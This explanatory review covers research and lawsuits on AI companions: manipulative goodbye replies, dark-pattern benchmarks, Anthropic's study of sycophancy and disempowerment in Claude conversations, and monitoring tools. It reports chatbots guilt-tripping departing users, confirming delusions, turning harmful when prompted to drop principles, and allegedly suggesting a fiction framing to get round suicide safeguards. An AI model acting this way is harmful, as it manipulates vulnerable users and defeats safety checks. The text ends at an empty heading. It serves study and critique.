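The researchers tested the tactics in three experiments with more than 3,300 US adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. The software then prompted them to send a goodbye, and Jessie replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative lines based on the audit. People could then click a prominent "End Conversation" button or stay for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid them for any extra time but hadn't told them they would.

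After the polite farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent about 0.25 messages each. After the teaser, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages each, more than 14 times as many, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of "up to 14×". The other four lines kept people for 42 to 63 seconds and produced between four and seven times as many messages as the polite farewell.

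These differences are too large to be chance, but the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of manipulation. Every manipulative line called for an answer, while "Goodbye and take care" closed the conversation. The experiment had no harmless line that also invited a reply, such as "Same time tomorrow?", so we can't tell how much of the extra chat came from the manipulation and how much from the invitation to reply. The participants also said goodbye because the software told them to, and someone who needs to sleep or collect a child from school may be harder to delay.

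Afterwards, people rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt on reading Jessie's reply. The researchers checked which of these feelings explained the extra chat. Curiosity explained some of the teaser's effect. Angrier people sent more messages and wrote more words but didn't stay longer, which fits people sending a quick complaint before leaving. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the increase.

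The finding about enjoyment matters because a company could otherwise argue that people stayed because they were having fun. The second experiment, with 1,160 people, supports the finding. Those who got the teaser rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with about 51 for those who got a polite goodbye, but both groups rated their enjoyment at around 57.

The teaser is worse than a television cliffhanger because it arrives after the person has said they want to stop, and because the chatbot may have nothing in particular to tell them. Arousing curiosity isn't manipulative in itself. In a later experiment, people rated the teaser as more manipulative than a neutral ending.

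Politeness may also have kept people in the chat, although the researchers did not measure it with a rating scale. They read 250 conversations in which the person sent at least one more message after a manipulative line. The person answered politely in 43% of them and repeated that they were leaving in 75%. One participant offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST" after Jessie grabbed them by the arm. Others were less polite, including one who wrote "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol" after Jessie begged them to stay.

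In the second experiment, the teaser worked just as well when people had chatted for five minutes before the goodbye as when they had chatted for 15. That may not hold for guilt appeals. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that these appeals exploit people's urge to care for someone in distress, and predicts that they will work better on users who are more attached. A 15-minute chat with Jessie is a poor test of that prediction. De Freitas and his co-authors say that researchers still need to study long-term use, teenagers and people who rely on a companion for emotional support, where harm seems most likely.

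### What the tactics cost the companies

Manipulative goodbyes can also drive customers away. In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange on an imaginary companion app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it on a 100-point scale. The rating was 46 after a neutral ending, 60 after pressure to respond, 70 after emotional neglect and 74 after restraint. People were also more inclined to warn others about the app after reading any of the three manipulative endings than after the neutral one.

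Restraint and neglect raised the app's perceived legal liability from 58 to 76. People were also more likely to think the company deserved to be sued, although those scores were low: 17 after the neutral ending, 37 after restraint and 31 after neglect. They were reacting to a single line from an app that nobody had used, so their answers may be a poor guide to what attached customers would do.

The teaser, the most effective tactic in the first experiment, had no significant effect on any of these measures. Complaining that a user is leaving too soon, the most common tactic in the audit, slightly raised perceived liability but none of the other measures. A company that fears losing customers might therefore drop the pleading and the arm-grabbing, but that fear gives it little reason to drop the teasers.

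### What automation adds

A host who wants to make it awkward to leave a party has to notice that a guest is going and think of something to say. An app can do both automatically for every user. The researchers detected goodbyes with a list of 60 phrases. A companion app could do the same with a few lines of code, or use a modern language model, which can recognize goodbyes without a list.

Suppose an app has 10 million conversations a day, users say goodbye in 12% of them, and the app answers 37% of those goodbyes manipulatively. That makes 444,000 manipulative replies a day. If each one adds 27 seconds, as "You're leaving already?" did in the experiment, the app gains about 3,300 hours of use a day, though few users would remember losing half a minute.

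A company can also run A/B tests on its replies to goodbyes and keep whichever reply keeps people talking longest. If it counted messages, De Freitas's results suggest that it would choose the teaser. It might do so even if it also tracked who later quit, because people didn't seem to hold the teaser against the app. The company could end up manipulating users this way without anyone intending to. OpenAI's A/B test favoured flattery in much the same way, by counting how often people came back. The audit doesn't show that any companion company has run such tests on goodbyes.

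The same control makes the problem easy to fix, since a developer could add a line to the system prompt telling the chatbot to accept a user's first goodbye. Flourish shows that an app can let users leave this way. It focuses on mental wellness, belongs to a public benefit corporation and had no advertising or paid extras at the time of the study. Any of these differences might explain why it didn't discourage users from leaving, but one app is too few to tell which matters most.

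### A catalogue of dark patterns

Companies can also steer chatbot users at other moments, such as when they sign up, share a secret or reach the limit of a free plan. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the digital rights non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, lists 37 dark patterns that could appear in chatbots and sorts them into five groups.

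| Group | An example from the report |
|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | Meta AI promised to keep a secret, although company staff may be able to read chats |
| Informationally misleading design | Replika describes its chatbot as "a companion that truly cares" |
| User autonomy compromised for engagement | Replika rewards people for logging in on consecutive days |
| False social and emotional connection | A companion discusses what it "liked" about a film it says it watched |
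| Incentivized and coercive monetization | Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that required a paid upgrade to view |

The list covers dark patterns that chatbots could use, but it doesn't measure how often any of them occurs. The researchers started with dark patterns that others had described in websites, games and other technology, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples. They found some in news reports and others by trying chatbots themselves, but for some patterns they found none. They know of no chatbot company that charges people to keep something they already have, such as a companion's memory of them, and have no evidence that companies time advertisements for moments when a user is vulnerable.

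Some entries are also debatable. When the researchers asked ChatGPT and Claude about furniture for a particular style of room, both chatbots asked for the room's dimensions and the user's budget. The report lists this as an example of coaxing people into sharing more than they intended, though it concedes that such questions can be helpful. A good furniture shop would ask them too. More broadly, the report argues that patterns become more worrying in combination, as when an app first encourages attachment and then uses it to sell a subscription.

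General-purpose chatbots also use teasers like those in the farewell study. Joshi and her co-authors show ChatGPT ending an answer by hinting at something more and offering, "If you want, I'll tell you what it is". This may help someone researching a holiday, but it can also keep people chatting after they have got what they came for.

### How often models foster attachment

Researchers have built several benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) to measure this kind of behaviour. They mostly test the underlying models rather than companion apps, whose makers add their own characters and instructions.

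*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts and used three of those models to check all the replies for dark patterns. On average, they found the dark pattern being tested for in 48% of replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, at 30%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had the highest, at 61%. One of the six categories was "user retention", defined as trying to build a sense of friendship with the user, especially in ways that misrepresent what a chatbot is. It appeared in 77% of the relevant replies, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

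The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke dark patterns, and each test was a single message and reply, so those rates don't mean that chatbots manipulate people in half of ordinary conversations. One category, harmful content, covers responses such as helping a user commit a crime, which is dangerous but isn't necessarily manipulative. The tested models are also old by now.

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested how four models handle companionship, using 368 prompts based on psychological theory and what users say about their chatbots. All four, including one from Anthropic's Claude 4 family, encouraged companionship much more often than they set boundaries.

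The more recent *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) scores chatbots over whole conversations. Claude Sonnet 4 played four users, including a 58-year-old widowed retiree who begins with small talk. In conversations of up to 12 exchanges, the simulated user treated the chatbot more and more like a person, declared affection for it or relied on it for decisions. Some conversations included all three behaviours, and others included none, for comparison. Another copy of Claude Sonnet 4 then scored every reply on a scale from 0 to 3, where 0 meant keeping a boundary, 1 meant neutral and 3 meant actively encouraging the attachment.

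The team tested eight models that people could use for free in April 2026. Averaged over 100 conversations each, the scores were:

| Company | Model and average score (0 to 3, lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 0.14; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.26 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5-nano: 0.39; GPT-5: 0.40 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.80; Gemini 3 Flash: 0.82 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast: 0.82; an older fast Grok model: 0.99 |

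The averages look mild because they include conversations in which the user sought no attachment. When the user pushed in all three ways at once, Gemini 3 Flash and both Grok models scored above 1.5 by the 12th exchange, while the two Claude models stayed below 0.5. Grok 4.1 Fast told a user who was relying on it to make decisions, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments."

A Claude model and GPT-5.2 scored the same conversations and ranked the models in almost the same order. This reduces the concern that the Claude judge ranked other Claude models best because of bias. The gaps between models differed much more between the two judges. The worst model's score was seven times the best model's when Claude was the judge, but only 2.4 times when GPT-5.2 was. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the scores.

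Models from the same company scored similarly, regardless of size. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the behaviour depends on how each company trains its models after pretraining, which would mean companies can change it.

A related benchmark, *CogManip* (2026), tested 13 models for 15 manipulative strategies in longer conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro and three Chinese models, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2, scored worst. All four are among the most capable models tested, so manipulation may increase with ability, but GPT-5.4 was more capable than three of them and wasn't in the worst group.

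A model that behaves well by default may behave differently under a companion company's instructions. HumaneBench, a test by the group Building Humane Technology, scored 15 models across 800 scenarios on principles such as respect for users' attention, according to the technology site Built In. The news site ForkLog reports that models encouraged people to keep chatting even after hours of conversation. When the testers told the models to disregard humane principles, 10 of the 15 began to behave harmfully. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were among those that did not.

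### What companions do for loneliness

There is decent evidence that companion apps can help their users. De Freitas also led research that found talking to an AI companion reduces loneliness, largely because people feel heard. In one of its datasets, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Singh and colleagues cite two other studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did, and a survey in which some Replika users said the app had stopped them thinking about suicide. The survey result rests on users' own accounts, and later researchers have raised doubts about how to interpret it.

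However, Singh and colleagues also cite four papers that link companion use to greater loneliness on average, with a subgroup of users becoming more emotionally dependent. Joshi and colleagues cite one of these papers as evidence that extensive use can leave people lonelier and more isolated.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Lonely people are more likely to seek out a companion app, so a link between use and loneliness doesn't show that the app caused the loneliness. A short daily chat may also help someone who would be worse off spending the whole evening with the app. If so, tactics that prolong conversations could make a helpful product harmful. This is a reasonable guess, but confirming it would require a long experiment comparing apps that let users say goodbye with apps that try to manipulate them into staying.

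A person can feel heard in a 15-minute conversation with a companion app and then leave. Nothing in the research on loneliness suggests that the app has to plead with people to stay in order to comfort them.

### Letting people leave

Joshi and her co-authors recommend several changes that companies could make without waiting for laws on companion apps. The most direct is a clean exit, in which the chatbot lets a conversation end and never responds to a goodbye by guilt-tripping the user or simulating distress. De Freitas's first experiment came closest to testing this. People who received a polite farewell left within seconds, but the experiment didn't measure whether this made them feel better.

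The report also suggests making simulated emotion opt-in, so that a chatbot doesn't claim to miss people or have feelings unless the user has asked for that role play. Adults who enjoy it could still choose it, but the change would be harder to introduce in an app that people already use. When Replika removed erotic role play, some users reacted as though they were grieving, and some people who had grown attached to GPT-4o were distressed when OpenAI retired it. It would be safer for a company to start with new accounts and give existing users plenty of warning. Telling people that the feelings are fictional may do little, because people can respond emotionally to a chatbot while knowing what it is.

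Usage summaries would show people how long and how often they chat, and would come with tools for limiting their time. How a company presents such tools matters. ChatGPT already suggests a break after a long session, but the version that Joshi's team examined offered "Keep chatting" as a large black button, while the option to leave was small, plain text that read "This was helpful".

The report recommends labelling paid content clearly and keeping the user's bond with the chatbot out of any offer to upgrade. Labels alone may not be enough, since in one shopping experiment "Sponsored" tags did not significantly reduce a chatbot's influence. Keeping the bond out of offers seems more useful for companion apps, where the problem is often that the user recognizes the sales pitch but doesn't want to disappoint a friend.

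Joshi and her co-authors did not test any of these changes. Researchers have tested two other protections, both of which use a second AI system to monitor the companion. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) describes SHIELD, a language model that checks a companion's replies and intervenes when one seems emotionally unhealthy. Across five models, it cut the rate of inappropriate replies from 10–16% to 3–8% and left 95% of appropriate exchanges alone, but more than a third of its interventions were false alarms. The researchers tested it on invented single-turn exchanges, not on relationships that had built up over months.

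The second system works for the user rather than the company. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool in which an animated dog warns people when a chatbot uses a dark pattern. To test it, the researchers had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot set up to manipulate them. People followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without the tool and 53.7% with warnings that appeared at the moment of manipulation.

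The other versions of the tool, which either briefed people about dark patterns beforehand or showed warnings that required a written response, did not help significantly. Most people in every group failed to flag a single manipulative message, even though the simple warnings changed people's behavior. A timely prompt may therefore protect people better than teaching them to spot manipulation. Each group had only about 30 people, so the result needs to be replicated, ideally with people who are fond of the chatbot and are trying to end a conversation with it.

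## Harmful influence in 1.5 million Claude conversations

Benchmarks and experiments can show that a chatbot can distort someone's judgment, but not how often this happens when people use it for their own purposes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to find out, covering about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI model graded each conversation for the risk that it would distort the user's beliefs, values or decisions. Two of the four authors, including the lead author, worked at Anthropic.

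The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. At that rate, a popular chatbot could have tens of thousands of such conversations a day. But the rate is a rough estimate, because when cases are this rare, even a very accurate grader can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the three kinds of distortion with a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince the person that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there, which would distort their beliefs. It might pressure them, without their noticing, into ranking economic needs above the environment, which would distort their value judgment. Or the person might know the facts and care about the forest but, being short of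 time, ask the chatbot to write their public comment. If they send a comment that doesn't reflect their view, the chatbot has distorted their action.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did after the conversation, so the researchers measured disempowerment potential, the risk of such distortion, and graded it from none to severe.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Severe |
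|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude doesn't correct a mistaken statistic | Claude tells the user they are right about a government plot |
| Value judgments | The user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on a moral question | The user says they trust only Claude's ethical guidance |
| Actions | The user asks whether to send a message now | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

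They also graded four conditions that might make distortion more likely: being in a vulnerable state, being attached to Claude, depending on it to get through the day, and treating it as an authority. None of these is harmful in itself; patients, for example, usually have good reason to treat doctors as authorities.

### How one AI graded another's conversations

Anthropic did the work with Clio, a tool (since renamed Anthropic Insights) that lets its staff study conversations without reading them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as most coding help, and those where the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each one and described what happened. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. The researchers saw the totals and the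 summaries.

To check the grading, one person graded 50 conversations on all seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 matched 74% of these 350 grades and came within one level of 96%. In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, the small model had discarded about 12% of those that the larger one would have graded moderate or severe.

Coming within one level is an easy standard on a four-level scale, and errors of one level could greatly inflate the severe rates. Moderate risks to beliefs were about five times as common as severe ones. If Claude had graded one in ten of the truly moderate conversations as severe, more than half of the conversations it graded as severe would really have been moderate.

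Some of the mistakes are visible in the results. Among the conversations in which users supposedly treated Claude as an authority, the researchers found many where the user had told Claude to call them "Master". One group that Claude had graded as moderately vulnerable were mostly writing fiction about characters in distress. Another group, counted under distorted actions, had asked for complete news articles to post online, which may be bad for readers but hardly shows that the users were losing control of their own lives.

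AI grading also depends heavily on how researchers word their instructions. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a Stanford study of 249,834 Claude conversations, compared an AI's labels with the researchers' own on a small public sample. At first the labels matched only 56% of the time.

### Turning rates into totals

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe risks to value judgments appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and severe risks to actions in about 1 in 6,000. Mild cases of each kind appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

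At a rate of one in 1,300, about 77,000 of every 100 million conversations would carry a severe risk to beliefs. The same calculation gives 48,000 for value judgments and 17,000 for actions. We can't add these figures together, because one conversation may count in several categories. Sharma and colleagues make a similar calculation for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which they consider a conservative figure for the largest services. They also estimate that such a chatbot would have around 300,000 conversations a day with severely vulnerable people, many of whom may be getting useful help.

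These totals assume that the grader is right. Suppose it catches every severe case but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other conversations. That sounds excellent, since it would be right about 99.9% of them. But in 1.3 million conversations there would be 1,000 real cases and about 1,300 false alarms, so most of the flags would be wrong. The problem gets worse as the real cases get rarer:

| Severe risk to | Assumed true rate | Real cases per 100 million | False alarms per 100 million | Share of flags that are right |
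|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 77,000 | 100,000 | 43% |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | 48,000 | 100,000 | 32% |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 17,000 | 100,000 | 14% |

The error rate of 1 in 1,000 used here is invented, and the real one must be lower, because Claude flagged only 1 in 1,300 conversations for severe risks to beliefs, mistakes included. But the real error rate could be 1 in 2,600, in which case about half of those flags were mistaken and the published rate is about twice what it should be.

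A check on 50 conversations can't rule that out, especially since the researchers deliberately oversampled severe ones. They suggest that discarding irrelevant conversations first may have reduced false alarms, but they didn't measure the effect. It would help to have people read a few hundred flagged conversations, shared with the users' consent, and count how many deserved the flag. Missed cases lower the estimate, so the true rate could also be higher than the published one. OpenAI similarly warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change its own figures on rare mental health crises.

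The main uncertainty is whether Claude Opus 4.5 grades conversations correctly, and sampling error matters much less. The sample contained more than 1,000 conversations graded severe for beliefs and about 250 for actions, which is enough to estimate precisely how often the model gives that grade.

### Where the risk is concentrated

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind. The rate was around 5% for health and wellness and for society and culture, but below 1% for software development. About 40% of all the conversations involved software, which lowers the overall average. The same model could have a much higher average if more of its users talked about relationships.

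Sycophancy was the usual cause when users' beliefs were at risk. Claude often agreed with what the user already suspected, in language like "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain", but seldom invented facts. Some users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. Others asked whether someone's glances and emoji meant love, and Claude said yes. In most of these conversations, the user built on each confirmation and the claims grew.

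Risks to users' value judgments arose mostly when Claude judged other people. Users asked whether they were wrong or whether their partner was a narcissist, and Claude answered firmly after hearing only one side. Risks to users' actions typically arose when Claude wrote complete scripts for them. It wrote their romantic messages word for word, sometimes over 50 to 100 exchanges, and advised them to wait three or four hours before sending one.

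These descriptions show what can go wrong, but they probably make the typical case sound worse than it was. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the tool tends to interpret conversations too negatively, partly because its instructions favour descriptions that name harmful behaviour clearly. It may describe ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". The appendix recommends using fixed categories instead to measure how common something is, as Sharma's team did for its rates.

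### Potential, harm and regret

A conversation with severe potential for harm may not cause any. When Claude tells a woman that her husband is abusive, he may really be abusive, and a shy person may be delighted with the message Claude wrote for them. Neither Claude nor the model that grades the conversation can check the user's story.

The researchers found signs that some users had been harmed. In 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100), users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Some ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements, and most still held the belief. In 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600), users seemed to have taken an action that didn't reflect their values. Typically, they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The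 researchers found no such signs of distorted value judgments, perhaps because people rarely say that they have adopted someone else's values.

Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as a likely minimum, because someone who regrets a message may never come back to tell the chatbot. That's reasonable, but it assumes that the grader made few false alarms here too, and the researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples to check the grader against. The transcripts also can't show what people would have done without Claude, and some would have sent an equally bad message of their own.

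Anthropic stresses that people asked for these replies, with questions like "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?", and that Claude went along instead of encouraging them to think for themselves. Little of this looks like deliberate manipulation by the AI. In many cases, the user was handing over a decision, which can be sensible, for example when someone can't afford a lawyer and needs to answer a letter from their landlord.

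Disempowerment potential is a broader category than manipulation. It covers telling a frightened person that strangers are certainly following them, which weakens their ability to reason even if they asked and the effect was unintended. It also covers writing a breakup message on request, which doesn't weaken anyone's ability to reason. The study's totals include both, so they aren't a count of manipulative conversations.

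### What users liked, and what changed over 2025

Claude users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, and this held for all three kinds of distortion. The share fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, but it stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs.

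People can't mark down a harm they haven't noticed, a weakness OpenAI also ran into when it trained ChatGPT on users' clicks. The ratings don't prove that users prefer to be misled, since each one covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a franker Claude.

Sharma's team also tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training according to what people are likely to prefer. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 conversations designed to get Claude to take over the user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model score them. The replies it scored highest were about as likely to take over the user's judgment as replies chosen at random, so the scoring did little to encourage or discourage the problem.

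Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than others, so the researchers could also look for changes over time. They graded more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before the sharp rise. If these models were the whole explanation, the rate would probably have jumped suddenly, but it rose over several months. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain the increase either, because the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating their conversations.

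The rise could be a side effect of better models. Suppose 30 of 1,000 rated conversations are potentially disempowering and 400 are complaints about wrong answers. If the next model makes half as many mistakes, 200 complaints disappear and the same 30 conversations go from 3% of the total to 3.75%. Anthropic says sycophancy has been declining from one generation of Claude to the next, which makes it harder to attribute the rise to models becoming more flattering.

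### Whether other chatbots are similar

The study covers one company's consumer chatbot, and a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, handled about 62% of the conversations. Other models behave differently and attract different people, so applying Claude's rates to ChatGPT, or to a companion app where hardly anyone writes code, is guesswork.

Sharma and colleagues published their grading instructions so that other companies could repeat the study, but none of Claude's main competitors appears to have released comparable figures. The closest are OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in crisis. Alongside these, Platformer reported, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. We can't compare OpenAI's figures directly with Anthropic's, because OpenAI counted people per week and Anthropic counted conversations. OpenAI also publishes test scores for how its models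 handle emotional reliance, but it says the error rates don't represent average use.

Nobody outside the companies can check such numbers. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told Guo in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. Reuel helps lead the AI Observatory, which has pooled 24,521 conversations with 52 models that users agreed to share. The collection is valuable for studying common uses, but at the rates found for Claude, it would contain only about 19 conversations with a severe risk to beliefs and four with a severe risk to actions.

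In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR, study roughly 250,000 conversations each. They chose their own questions and could publish unwelcome findings, but they saw only aggregated results, not the conversations themselves. The groups studied how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves them, so none tested the disempowerment figures.

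### Monitoring as a protection

Monitoring real conversations can show a developer which problems to fix. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An AI grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back, compared with 9% when the user didn't.

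Anthropic then wrote practice conversations with the same kinds of pressure, such as a lot of one-sided detail about a quarrel, and used them to train new models. It tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic had changed many other things between the two models, so it can't say how much the practice conversations contributed.

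This kind of monitoring helps future users more than current ones. Clio is designed not to reveal who took part in a conversation, so it can't warn someone who is becoming delusional. The disempowerment study also graded each conversation separately. A person who gradually hands over their decisions across 200 short chats might appear in the data as 200 mild cases. Anthropic says its safeguards have a similar gap because they mainly check individual exchanges. OpenAI has begun using summaries to spot dangers that only become clear over time, but so far only for self-harm and harm to others.

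Monitoring also reduces users' privacy, even if no employee reads their messages. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves, using invented medical chats as targets. They showed that an outsider could plant conversations that made Clio's summaries reveal someone else's details. An attacker who knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom could extract their medical history in up to 65% of cases, and was almost never wrong.

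Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because the planted chats would have to land in a small random sample of a huge number of chats, and outsiders don't know when it will take the sample. It also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit didn't properly test their kind of attack, and that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn about a study in advance. The risk to any one user is probably small today, but it would grow if Anthropic gave many more researchers access without stronger protections. Following users across conversations would catch dependence that grows slowly, but it would require keeping the kind of personal record that Clio was built to avoid.

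## Chatbots, teenagers and people in crisis: the lawsuits and the safeguards

Large studies of chatbot conversations can't show what happens to users after they close the app. Lawsuits sometimes can, because a family that sues may have the transcripts and know what happened afterwards. But these cases reach court because they ended badly, and a complaint gives only the plaintiff's side. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of court dockets on an app maker's website, found that as of 25 October 2026 no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

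The complaints mix two faults that need different remedies. One is manipulation, as when a chatbot claims to love a child or discourages him from confiding in anyone else. The other is failure to intervene, when someone tells a chatbot they are in danger and it keeps chatting. Failing to intervene doesn't bypass anyone's judgment, so a company could stop its chatbot from manipulating users and still fail people who needed help.

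### Character.AI and the Garcia case

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, especially one that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google. The founders had recently returned to Google as part of a $2.7 billion deal, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

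Garcia alleged that the app had caused her son's death by posing as a real person, a therapist and an adult lover. In messages that became public, the character told him not to hurt himself, but also said it would die if it lost him. In their last exchange, he suggested that he could come home to it right away, and it urged him to. A person who had read the earlier messages might have seen the danger in his words, but a model playing a fictional lover would probably give much the same answer to any user who spoke of coming home.

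The case therefore involves both faults. Telling a boy that a character would die without him is emotional pressure, much like the replies that De Freitas and his co-authors found companion apps giving to users who said goodbye. Missing what he may have meant by "home" is a failure to intervene. Character.AI announced a pop-up directing users to a suicide helpline only around the time Garcia sued.

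In the one substantive ruling, in May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed a claim of intentionally inflicting emotional distress but let most of the other claims against Character.AI proceed. The company had argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all the claims, and that product liability law did not apply because its app was not a product. Conway declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. She also held that the app was a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as the alleged lack of age checks, rather than ideas expressed within it.

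That distinction could determine how courts treat manipulation. A missing age check is clearly a matter of app design, but it is much less clear whether a chatbot's plea not to leave is a design defect or an expression of an idea. The case ended before anyone had to decide.

The two sides announced a settlement in principle in January 2026. In October the courts closed Garcia's suit and three other family suits against the company, and the families can't file them again. The terms of Garcia's settlement are not on the docket, and a settlement isn't a finding that the allegations were true. Character.AI also filed for bankruptcy in October, blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Investors once valued it at more than a billion dollars, but Disney was to buy some of its assets for $20 million, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets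 For $20 Million* (2026).

By then Character.AI had withdrawn open-ended chat, the feature at issue, from under-18s. It announced in October 2025 that they would lose access by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours of chat a day, and it planned to lower that limit as the date approached. They could still make stories and videos with the characters. A ban like this works even if a chatbot can't recognise a crisis, but the company has to know which users are children, and adults remain as exposed as before.

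### OpenAI and the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from showing his family signs of his distress, gave him information about methods and offered to help write a suicide note. They also say OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

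The allegation about his family comes closest to manipulation. A chatbot that encourages a boy to keep his distress secret cuts him off from people who might challenge what it tells him. Giving information about methods is a different fault, dangerous even if the chatbot pressures no one, and doing nothing about hundreds of flagged messages is a failure to intervene.

OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help, that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. His parents say that ChatGPT suggested how to get around them by telling him it could discuss suicide for a piece of fiction.

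Much of both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and answer a dangerous question in the next. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work best in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" in long ones. It said a model might point someone to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI has admitted this fault in general terms, but has not admitted that it caused Adam's death.

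Other families also sued OpenAI, filing seven suits on a single day in November 2025 that covered six adults and a 17-year-old (Fortune, 2025). The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". OpenAI had withdrawn an update to the same model that April because it flattered users.

A month later the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Police said that her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and then himself. According to a second Fortune report (2025), the estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother. If this is true, ChatGPT caused harm largely by agreeing with him.

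Soelberg's own estate sued separately in federal court, and in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt that case in favour of the state one. The ruling is procedural, but his reasoning could matter later. According to the Daily Journal, he said that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a company knew about, and that OpenAI may have known different things about the risks of self-harm and of harm to others.

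### Where the family suits stand in December 2026

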